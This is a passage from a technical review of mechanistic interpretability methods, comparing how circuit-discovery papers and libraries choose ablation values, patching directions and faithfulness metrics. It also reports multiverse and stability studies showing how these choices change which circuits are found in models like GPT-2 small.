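Tutorials teach much the same combination of settings. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* introduces IOI with prompts of equal length, gives each prompt with both possible answers, and uses the logit difference, partly because that metric is unaffected by components that merely make the model expect a name. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the ARENA training course to beginners. A companion to its IOI chapter, *The IOI circuit & activation patching*, likewise pairs prompts whose correct answers are swapped and uses the logit difference as the metric.

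The same choices appear outside TransformerLens. In *activation patching tutorial residual*, Rogers patches from clean to corrupted in nnsight, which has no helper that would suggest this direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, teaches the same direction and says the logit difference is often more informative than a single token's probability.

By the tests proposed earlier, there is fairly good evidence that researchers agree on using the logit difference. They can justify it with reasons about the model, they use it across libraries, and TransformerLens requires every user to supply a metric. *Whose Effect Is It?* calls normalised logit-difference recovery standard, citing Zhang and Nanda as well as Heimersheim and Nanda. But Nanda wrote the original TransformerLens and co-wrote both cited papers, so the software and the published advice aren't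 independent.

The case for a common direction is weaker. Zhang and Nanda tested only clean-into-corrupted patching, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, and left the comparison with the reverse, called noising, for later work. Chen and colleagues report that most circuit-finding research uses noising, whereas the TransformerLens helpers patch clean activations into corrupted runs. Noising is also the default in *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers.

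Some recent papers still use older choices. *Stochastic Chameleons* (2025) corrupts prompts with Gaussian noise at three standard deviations, citing Meng and colleagues. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses probability as its metric and patches in activations averaged over clean runs. The average suits a study of what many examples of a task have in common, but measuring probability could hide heads that work against the right answer.

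## How a circuit is scored

Patching can show that single components matter. To claim that a set of components carries out a task, a researcher has to test the whole set, usually by ablating everything else and checking how much of the behaviour remains. The result is the circuit's faithfulness. For IOI, Wang and colleagues defined it as the share of the full model's logit difference that the circuit keeps:

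faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference ÷ full model's logit difference) × 100%.

"Interpretability in the Wild" kept the circuit's 26 heads running at the token positions where each was thought to act. It replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and left the MLPs unchanged. The circuit scored 87%, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.1 against the full model's 3.56. A score can exceed 100% if the ablation removes components that reduce the logit difference, and it is negative if the remaining components give the wrong name the higher logit.

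### The order of averaging

Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Averaging across prompts before dividing gives 2 ÷ 2.5 = 80%. Dividing on each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. A reader couldn't tell from either figure that the circuit is far from the model on both prompts.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried both orders on the IOI circuit. Dividing first gave substantially higher percentages than averaging first, which is the order Wang and colleagues had used. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. As with recovery in patching, a small denominator is enough to produce a score that large.

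Miller and colleagues regard this spread as a defect of the circuit, since very high and very low scores may be cancelling out in the average. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that it is largely harmless. They find that extreme scores tend to occur where the full model's own behaviour is weak, so they result from dividing by a small number and not from the circuit. Both may be right about different prompts. A score of 20,000% is weak evidence about a circuit, but a score of 50% on a prompt where the model has a clear preference is a real shortfall. Reporting the gap in logits next to the ratio would help distinguish these cases.

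### Six choices and seven papers

Miller and colleagues list six choices that together define an ablation method:

1. Granularity. The parts may be whole layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, or sparse autoencoder features.
2. Component type. A researcher can ablate a node (a component's output, for everything downstream), an edge (that output as one later component receives it) or a complete path from input to output.
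3. Value. This may be zero, an average, noise, or the activation from another prompt.
4. Token positions. The ablation may apply at all positions or only at specified ones.
5. Direction. It may destroy the signal in a clean run or restore it in a corrupted run.
6. Set. The researcher may change the circuit itself or its complement, which is everything outside it.

The metric is also a choice. Miller et al. compared the methods of seven papers: Wang et al. on IOI, the ROME paper on factual recall, Vig et al. on gender bias, Conmy et al. on the automatic search method ACDC, Heimersheim and Janiak on a circuit for completing Python docstrings, Hanna et al. on a circuit for choosing a year later than a given one, and Nanda et al. on how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

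| Paper | Granularity | Component | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean | All | Restore | Circuit |
| ROME | Layers | Node | Clean | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node (path in discovery) | Mean | Specific | Destroy | Complement |
| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted | All | Destroy | Complement |
| Docstring | Heads | Node | Clean | All (specific in discovery) | Restore | Circuit |
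| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted | All | Destroy | Complement |
| Sports | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted | Specific | Destroy | Complement |

No two rows are the same, but the greater-than and sports studies differ only in token positions. The docstring row is uncertain because Miller and colleagues' appendix describes that test as ablating everything outside the circuit.

One test proposed earlier was whether papers that share a library also share settings. Miller and colleagues don't list the software behind each paper, but those that shared a library fairly clearly did not share all their settings. The gender bias study appeared in 2020, two years before TransformerLens. The IOI code is in the Easy-Transformer repository, and Nanda very probably used his own library for the sports study. Those two papers differ in granularity, component type and replacement value. Even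 if all six later papers had used TransformerLens, no two of them would have shared a complete method.

A likely reason is that TransformerLens left this step to its users. Seth and colleagues compared libraries for CircuitKIT and found no ready-made circuit evaluations in TransformerLens. Each team could run any ablation but had to write the scoring code itself.

### How far the IOI score moves

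Miller and colleagues changed one choice at a time and rescored the same IOI circuit. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. Ablating with activations from single prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position, instead of distinguishing positions as Wang and colleagues had, also lowered the scores.

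The original paper describes its circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so edge ablation at those positions is arguably the fairest test of it. The circuit's median score on that test was well above 100%. Miller and colleagues think that Wang and colleagues would have been much less confident in their circuit if they had seen such scores, and might have ended up with different edges.

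Some of the variation came from choices few readers would think to ask about. The circuit scored higher on prompts that name the repeated person first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") than on prompts that name the other person first. The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the averages. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per template.

The sports circuit shows why the replacement value can matter. The model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. Averages remove the information about the sport, so when Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model with them, it was right about a third of the time, as a random guess would be. When they used activations from a prompt about another athlete, it was never right, because that athlete always played a different sport and the activations pointed to a wrong answer. They add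 that this doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to locate where recall happens, not to find the complete circuit.

### A test with a known answer

None of this shows which score is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in GPT-2. Miller and colleagues therefore used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their two models outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4.

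The dispute concerns one edge, from the input to the attention head in the second layer. The only information the head uses from this edge is the position of each token:

- With zero ablation, the position information disappears and the model fails, so the edge belongs to the circuit.
- With an activation from another input, the position information stays the same, because position 3 is position 3 in every input. The model still works, so the edge doesn't belong.

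Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, but the methods searched by substituting activations from other inputs, or approximations of those activations. All three appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted the methods to work on edges and compared their results with the circuit that is correct when activations are replaced with those from other inputs. All three methods then recovered that circuit perfectly in both compiled models.

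These models are far simpler than GPT-2, but the argument doesn't depend on their size. Which edges a task needs depends on whether keeping track of positions is part of the task, and researchers decide that when they choose an ablation. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest ablating with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the model expect a name, and with averages if it should only choose between names. They also recommend testing a circuit in the terms that define it, for example by ablating edges to test a claim about edges.

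AutoCircuit is a library that works with TransformerLens models and makes it easy to compare zero, mean and replacement ablation. In its developers' timing test on a model with half a million parameters, it ran ACDC much faster than ACDC's own code.

### MIB's fixed rules

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) is an attempt to settle such choices deliberately. It fixes the tasks, the models, the metric and the corrupted partner of every prompt. Researchers upload circuits to a public leaderboard, which scores them on prompts the researchers haven't seen. This is closer to a written standard than a library default is, because anyone can follow the rules with any software. The paper calls the benchmark "a claim as to what should be considered important".

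They measure faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. Wang and colleagues' ratio has no m(∅), and subtracting it can change the score considerably. Take a full model with a logit difference of 4 and a circuit with 3. The plain ratio is 75%. If the fully ablated model has a difference of 1, f is 67%. If the ablation reverses the answer and the fully ablated model has −4, f is 88%, and a circuit with no preference between the two names would score 50%.

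*MIB* also separates two aims that researchers had pursued under the same name. Some want the components that help the model to succeed, while others want every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. The negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small are a good example. A circuit without them might prefer "Mary" more strongly than the model does, which is welcome for the first aim and an error for the second. The benchmark therefore has two measures, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD):

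CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

where C_k is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep at most a share k of the model's edges. Higher is better for CPR, and 0 is best for CMD. In practice, *MIB* measures f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines. A method whose circuits score 1.5 at nearly every size gets a CPR of about 1.5 and a CMD of about 0.5. One whose circuits all score 1 gets 1 and 0. CPR favours the first method and CMD the second.

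Integrating over circuit size avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives most of the weight to large circuits. If a method's circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model, the range up to half the edges adds 0.5 to CMD and the line from there to the full model adds 0.25. Random selection scores this total, 0.75, on IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits with up to 10% of the edges, which are closer to what a person could understand, account for only a tenth of the range.

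The best method on average was a version of EAP-IG. Circuits made of edges did better than circuits made of whole components. The choice of ablation during the search also had a large effect. Edge attribution patching (EAP) had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small when it used activations from the corrupted prompt, and 0.29 when it used average activations. *MIB* calls this expected, because the benchmark itself ablates with activations from the corrupted prompt.

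The methods ranked differently on a small model that the developers had trained to contain a known IOI circuit. For this model they report AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random edge from the true circuit above a random edge outside it. EAP scored 0.78 with averages and 0.73 with corrupted activations. Patching each edge exactly had the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small, but here it scored 0.28, worse than random selection at 0.44. A good CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right edges, although this result comes from a single model and may be partly due to the small number of examples, since exact patching is slow.

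*MIB*'s second track evaluates methods that locate a particular variable inside a model. On this track, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the model's own unprocessed dimensions.

### Who has adopted the benchmark's rules

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run on *MIB*. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the best entries had a CMD of 0.02, so there is hardly any room for improvement on that task. The best CPR rose from 2.30 to 2.43, with a method that averages the scores of four others. At that CPR, the circuits' preference for the right name, averaged over circuit sizes, is much stronger than the full model's. This counts as success if the aim is performance, but it is hard to see how such circuits explain what the model does.

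Three teams is a modest start for a standard, and four of the competition's eight organisers had also worked on the benchmark. The benchmark's formula is used somewhat more widely. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) uses it and reports that 125 of 817 scores fell outside the range from 0 to 1, with a low of −0.85 and a high of 2.49.

Other recent papers define faithfulness differently. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a "soft" version, which is the plain ratio, and a "hard" version, which checks whether the circuit and the model output the same token. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), faithfulness is the KL divergence between the circuit's and the model's output probabilities, so lower is better. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) compares the circuit's choice with the model's even when the model is wrong. On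 that measure, a circuit that correctly answers "Mary" every time loses points wherever the model makes a mistake.

### CircuitKIT's panel of scores

Seth and colleagues responded to the variety of metrics with CircuitKIT, a library that runs six evaluations with one command. Two measure faithfulness. The other four test whether a circuit is stable across data samples, still works when the input is reworded, outperforms random circuits of the same size, and transfers to a related task. The default metric is the logit difference, and the recommended search method is EAP-IG.

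Both faithfulness scores use the recovery formula from activation patching, with the circuit's run in place of the patched run. The patching score replaces activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation score replaces them with zeros or averages. In Seth and colleagues' own example, a 46-component IOI circuit in GPT-2 small scores 0.97 by patching and 0.33 by ablation. The same circuit could therefore be reported as a nearly complete explanation or as a failure, depending on which score a researcher published.

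They also compared six search methods on the same task, using zero ablation to compute the score, and counted how many of 15 well-established IOI heads each method found.

| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Known heads found |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 of 15 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 of 15 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 of 15 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 of 15 |
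| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 of 15 |

EAP-GP ties for first place by patching, finds the most known heads, and comes fifth by ablation. CD-T comes first by ablation but finds no known heads, because 12 of its top 15 components are MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact when they tested their circuit, so the circuit could depend on MLPs without including them. The two analyses may therefore contradict each other less than the last column suggests. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that ACDC's low scores come partly from forcing its results into a fixed number of components.

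Seth and colleagues credit Miller and colleagues with showing that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods, but Miller and colleagues' main results concern how a given circuit's score changes and which circuit counts as correct. CircuitKIT's own table is better evidence for reversed rankings.

CircuitKIT runs on the 2.x series of TransformerLens. Unless it overrides that series' loading defaults, zeroing a head leaves the head's value bias in place, so the zeros in the table may not mean the same thing as they would in nnsight.

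A panel shows users that the scores disagree, but they still have to decide which one to believe. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) suggests that relying on faithfulness can lead them to the wrong circuit. When the same method found two circuits of the same size, the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on new prompts. In one group of such misranked pairs, scored with zero ablation, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score reduced performance on new prompts by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average excludes the pairs that faithfulness ranked correctly, so the typical loss would be smaller. Comparing a circuit with an accepted one doesn't solve the problem, because *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) found that moderate overlap between two circuits predicts little about how faithful one is to the other's task.

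### A framework that leaves the ablation open

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, still find that different methods use "incompatible metrics". They propose to evaluate every method on five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is the agreement between the importance a method assigns to components and the effect of intervening on them.
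- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
- Stability is whether the result survives a new random seed, small changes of settings or a paraphrase.
- Causal validity covers necessity, sufficiency and specificity to the behaviour.
- Human interpretability is whether an explanation helps people to predict or repair the model.

The sufficiency score, listed here under causal validity, is what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness. The necessity score is 1 minus the share of performance that remains after the circuit is ablated. It may do little to separate good circuits from bad ones. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that the rest of the model scored uniformly low once a circuit was removed, whichever method had found the circuit.

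Even this framework uses both orders of averaging. The sufficiency score divides one average by another, as Wang and colleagues' score does. A second measure, counterfactual effect recovery, computes a ratio for each pair of prompts and then averages the ratios. Barez and colleagues warn that its denominator can be close to zero, and point to a newer version that stays between 0 and 1. Bounding the score prevents near-zero denominators from producing absurd averages, but it could also hide how far a circuit overshoots the model.

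One of their stability measures could be applied directly to the problem Miller and colleagues raised. It is the highest result across a set of reasonable settings minus the lowest, divided by the mean. For the scores of 0.97 and 0.33 in CircuitKIT's example, this gives 0.98, so the gap between them is about as large as their average.

Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and say its metrics are not uniquely correct. Their formulas replace ablated activations with "some reference values" but don't specify which. Two teams could both follow the framework, one using zeros and the other using averages, and disagree about whether a circuit is sufficient.

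## What happens when settings vary within one library

Miller and colleagues rescored one known circuit, mostly changing a single setting at a time. Two researchers using the same library may differ in several settings at once, and those settings affect both which circuit they find and how they score it. Recent studies have measured how much such researchers' results could differ.

### Running every defensible analysis

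In a multiverse analysis, a researcher lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs every combination of them (each called a specification), and counts how often the conclusion changes. One researcher runs all the analyses, unlike in the brain imaging studies that gave the same data to many teams. Steegen and colleagues proposed the method for psychology in 2016, after others had shown that an analyst with enough freedom to make undisclosed choices can present almost anything as significant. Mahale applied it to circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026).

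Suppose a library offers three ablation values, two metrics and two thresholds, which makes 12 specifications. Six lead to the conclusion that early layers perform the task, four point to late layers and two to middle layers. Of the 66 possible pairs of specifications, 15 + 6 + 1 = 22 agree, so the other 44, or 67%, disagree. Mahale calls this share the flip rate. In general,

F = 1 − [Σ n_c(n_c − 1)] ÷ [N(N − 1)],

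where N is the number of specifications and n_c the number that lead to conclusion c.

The flip rate is the chance that two analysts picking specifications at random would reach different conclusions. Real analysts don't pick at random, and if most of them keep a library's defaults, they will agree far more often than the flip rate implies. But other defaults might have led them to agree on a different conclusion.

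### How far two circuits overlap

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) compares finding a circuit to estimating a quantity from a sample. An edge's importance varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half the mean. With EAP, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Researchers combine each edge's scores over a sample of prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges, so changing the sample or the way the scores are combined can produce a different circuit.

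Méloux and colleagues compare circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edges in common.

Their most striking example comes from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. The task was to complete a phrase with a later year than the one in the prompt. They ran seven configurations of the EAP-IG library. One configuration ablated with averages, summed the scores, and gave a circuit of 28 edges. Another ablated with activations from the corrupted prompt, took the median score, and gave a circuit of 10 edges. The index was 0.086, which means the two circuits shared three edges: 3 ÷ (28 + 10 − 3) = 0.086.

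Some of this gap is due to size, since the index would be only 0.36 even if all 10 edges were among the 28. A third configuration, which changed the ablation but still summed the scores, gave 16 edges and an index of 0.571, which is 16 ÷ 28, so all 16 edges were in the larger circuit. Most of the disagreement therefore appeared when the researchers switched from the sum to the median, a choice that few papers would discuss. The 28-edge circuit gave a different output from the full model on 19% of prompts and the 10-edge circuit on 20%, so this score is no reason to prefer either circuit.

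The results on the other tasks are less clear. On IOI in the same model, one configuration shared only one edge with the most typical circuit, but both circuits' predictions differed from the model's on about 69% of prompts, so neither explained much. On subject–verb agreement, which tests whether the model predicts a singular or plural verb, all seven configurations had an index of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit.

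Circuits also stay partly stable when settings vary. Méloux and colleagues varied five settings at once and found 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. The circuits differed in which edges they included, but only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the edge from head 9.9 to the logits appeared in 84%.

Méloux and colleagues also kept the settings fixed and resampled the prompts 100 times. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index between such repeats is above 0.8. IOI in GPT-2 small scored 0.67. Of the eight model–task combinations in their results table, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small passed.

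### 15,840 specifications for one task

Mahale asked whether differences between circuits would change what a researcher says about a model. The motive was legal, since the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the systems' general logic, and a circuit could be part of that documentation. The documentation would be of little use if a second analyst with the same model and library would have written something incompatible.

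Mahale used AutoCircuit, the library that accompanies Miller and colleagues' work, to study IOI in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied seven search objectives, seven kinds of ablation, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three thresholds, two prompt formats and five random samples of prompts. Two kinds of ablation don't use a corrupted prompt, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption, and 7 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 18,480 specifications in total. An error in the library crashed every run with one of the search objectives, which left 15,840 specifications.

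A fixed program then turned each circuit into a claim about whether it lies mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The threshold admitted no edges in 8,279 specifications, so only the other 7,561 produced a claim.

Among those specifications, 73.2% of pairs led to different claims, not far from the maximum of about 89% that nine equally common claims would give. The most common claim, with 41% of specifications, was that a distributed set of components in early layers performs the task. The next most common, with 28%, was that a sparse set of components in late layers does. The median Jaccard index between circuits was 0.04.

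Mahale then calculated the flip rate between specifications that share one setting. Sharing a metric reduced the rate most, to 59.4%. The rate was 70.1% for specifications with the same kind of ablation and 73.1% for those with the same sample of prompts. Agreeing on any single setting would therefore have solved little. Agreeing on two might help more than agreeing on one, because the combination of ablation and corruption accounted for 79% of the variation in circuit size. Mahale's table covers shared settings only one at a time, so it does not test this.

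### The effect of circuit size

Circuit size strongly affects these results. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and about 18% of pairs consisted of one circuit of the smallest size and one of the largest. Such a pair can't have an index above 0.001, even if the large circuit contains every edge of the small one. Circuits of very different sizes also tend to get different claims, because size is part of the claim.

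When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to about 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42%, so the search methods were finding something real about the model.

| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
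| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% averages two very different situations. All circuits of 5,000 edges or more led to the same claim, which is unsurprising because circuits that large involve most of the model. Without the two sizes in that range, the figure is about 45%. The random circuits have a similar problem. A random set of 1,000 edges always leads to the same claim, but only because it touches every head and MLP in GPT-2 small.

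Another reason for caution is that Mahale discarded 52% of the specifications, at very different rates for different metrics. The rate was 0.3% for comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much performance falls when a researcher removes the circuit. It was 68% for the logit difference, the metric most tutorials teach. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications, although the design gave it 25%, and the logit difference accounts for 17%.

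Mahale calls the flip rate a lower bound because AutoCircuit lacks some defensible options, such as Li and Janson's optimal ablation. This doesn't follow, since new specifications could agree with the existing ones and reduce the rate.

The study is a single-author preprint that covers one model and one task. Mahale fixed the main analysis in advance and reports the weaknesses above in detail, which is more than most circuit papers do. A replication on Pythia-160m was planned but had not been run as of August 2026. Until someone repeats the work, 73% is best read as the result for one grid on IOI, not as the rate at which interpretability researchers disagree.

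### Different edges, same computation

A high flip rate would matter less if the different circuits performed the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence that this can happen. The researchers studied a copying task in five Pythia models, in which the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, and has to output D. They drew the tokens from four ranges of frequency in the training data, plus a mixture, and took three samples of each. They then ran AutoCircuit's version of ACDC on each sample, with fixed settings for each model, and obtained 75 circuits.

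The average Jaccard index between circuits from different frequency ranges was between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. The average for two samples from the same range was only slightly higher. In the largest model, it was 0.366 across ranges and 0.385 within a range. Most of the variation therefore arose even when the kind of input stayed the same.

To test what the differing edges did, the researchers then started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one condition. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. If they had performed a special computation for rare words, for example, they should have helped mainly with rare words. In a separate test on models above 70 million parameters, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in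 another frequency range. The models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time.

To check that the test doesn't always find the same computation, they also trained small transformers to solve a task by either of two mechanisms, depending on the first token. Edges specific to one mechanism gave no benefit on the other, so the method can detect a real difference, at least in a small artificial model.

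The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rare tokens scored 92% on common tokens, but circuits found with common tokens scored 72% on rare tokens. The researchers attribute the gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits. They found a similar split between structure and function on subject–verb agreement, though with fewer tests. Both tasks are simple, and all five models belong to one family.

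They also found that one scoring choice had a large effect. A researcher can keep only the edges that ACDC selected, or keep every outgoing edge of the components involved. For the edges common to all conditions, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Mahale anticipated the argument that the circuits might differ only on paper, and checked whether pairs of them were right on the same IOI prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts. Some agreement arises by chance, so Mahale also calculated Cohen's kappa,

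κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement to expect if the two circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Across all pairs it was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

Mahale's study and the Pythia study compared circuits of very different quality, so the apparent contradiction between their results may not be real. Mahale's smallest circuits, those with 10 edges, make up a third of the pool and were right on about 51% of prompts, no better than guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do a task are not evidence that a model has several ways of doing it. In the Pythia study, every circuit from the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

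Mahale's more accurate circuits are harder to dismiss. Accuracy reached 95% at the top of the range, but kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size. However, kappa measures only whether circuits make the same mistakes, so two circuits containing the same mechanism could still have a low kappa if each lacks different supporting edges and therefore fails on different prompts.

The Pythia circuits might not pass this test either. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. But the circuits in that study were 88% to 96% accurate, and circuits that accurate would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The evidence for a shared computation therefore has to come from the transfer and replacement tests, which Mahale did not run.

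The studies also varied different things, with one changing the input under fixed settings and the other mainly changing the settings. The Pythia researchers did try a different search method, EAP-IG, but at the same circuit size it recovered only 2% to 15% of the larger models' accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC. Changing the settings can therefore produce a circuit that doesn't work, as well as a different circuit that does. The two sets of results are compatible, but they don't show how often different settings lead to circuits that both work but compute the answer differently. To find out, somebody would have to repeat Mahale's grid, keep only the circuits that perform the task well, and test whether each one's distinctive edges help the others.

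### Declaring settings and reviewing in public

Mahale proposes that anyone who submits a circuit as evidence should first declare the specification space, meaning every defensible setting with a citation for each. The submitter would also publish the code that turns circuits into claims and report the share of specifications that support their claim. An auditor with a tolerance of 20% would accept the claim only if at least 80% of specifications support it. The most common IOI claim would fail this test because only 41% of specifications support it.

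This rule is attractive because a regulator wouldn't have to decide which settings are right. But whoever writes the list of settings can influence the result. Leaving out inconvenient settings raises the share, and so does adding several near-copies of a favourable one. Mahale included only settings from published implementations. This is a reasonable safeguard against invented settings but a weak test of quality, since Zhang and Nanda's experiments give reasons to distrust some published choices. Broad support across settings also isn't independent confirmation in Wimsatt's sense, because every specification runs on the same library.

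Another approach is to keep only the parts of a circuit that survive repetition. The Pythia researchers recommend at least three extractions, and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical guarantee. They delete each example from the dataset with probability p, search for a circuit in what remains, and repeat this many times. An edge is in the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the repeats, and out if the search rejects it that often. Otherwise the method makes no decision. With high confidence, the decisions then stay the same for any dataset that differs by at most

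r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p⌋

additions, removals or substitutions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. If p and τ are both 0.9, r is 4. In GPT-2 small, this gave circuits with up to 80% fewer edges and the same or better accuracy. The guarantee covers changes to the data only. If a researcher switched from averages to zeros, every certified edge could change.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the research community to work out its standards in public. Their paper, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describes a website where people could post replications, failed experiments and criticism of a paper at any time, and debate guidelines that remain open to revision. Much of this discussion already happens on forums and chat servers, where newcomers have trouble finding it.

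Their main example concerns small networks that had learned group operations, a form of abstract arithmetic. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed one explanation of how the networks worked, and in 2024 Stander and colleagues proposed a conflicting one. Both papers passed peer review. A third paper, in 2025, concluded that each was partly right and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare. The case shows that peer review can miss such conflicts, though ordinary publication resolved this one within about two years.

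Lan and colleagues expect some researchers to object that standards will restrict them, and answer that guidelines should set only minimum requirements. They cite as a precedent the rules biologists adopted for reporting microarray experiments. Getting people to participate is a harder problem, because replicating somebody else's work earns little credit. Lan and colleagues admit that their platform doesn't yet have the active users it depends on, and hope public profiles of people's reviews will help. A list of defensible settings for circuit discovery would be a sensible first project, because Mahale's rule requires one and the people submitting evidence have an interest in keeping the list short.

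## How SAELens ties sparse autoencoders to models and metrics

Researchers usually share a circuit as a list of components or edges, and others have to look for its settings in the paper or the code. A sparse autoencoder in SAELens's format comes with a settings file that records the model, the hook point and how the text was processed, because an autoencoder that works well on one set of activations may be meaningless on another.

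### The equations

Let a be one activation, written as a row of numbers. The encoder turns it into a longer vector f with one number per feature, and the decoder turns f into an approximation â of the original:

f = ReLU((a − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)

â = f W_dec + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is active only if its score is positive. Row i of W_dec, d_i, is the direction that feature i adds to the approximation. In the classic version, training minimises

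‖a − â‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Since version 6, SAELens always includes the length ‖d_i‖ in the second term. Without it, halving f_i and doubling d_i would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. AI Safety Foundation's *Sparse Autoencoder loss*, from another library, sums the feature values without these lengths. The same λ can therefore penalise features by different amounts in the two libraries, unless something else fixes the lengths.

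### What a release contains

A released autoencoder consists of a file of weights, `sae_weights.safetensors`, and a file of settings, `cfg.json`. The user loads both by giving `SAE.from_pretrained` the name of a release and an identifier within it. For example, the release `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, includes the identifier `layer_12/width_16k/canonical`. The identifier doesn't always contain the hook point, but users can find it in the settings under `hook_name`. In this example, the activations come from `blocks.12.hook_resid_post`, the residual stream leaving the thirteenth layer. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* describes the main settings.

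| Setting | What it records | A typical mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| `model_name` | The model that supplied the activations | Using a base model's autoencoder on the chat version |
| `hook_name` | The place in the model | Taking the stream before a layer instead of after it |
| `context_size` | The number of tokens in each training passage | Analysing much longer texts |
| `prepend_bos` | Whether passages began with a start-of-text token | Adding or omitting the token |
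| `normalize_activations` | Any rescaling before the encoder | Supplying activations on the original scale |
| `model_from_pretrained_kwargs` | Options for loading the model | Processing the weights when training didn't |

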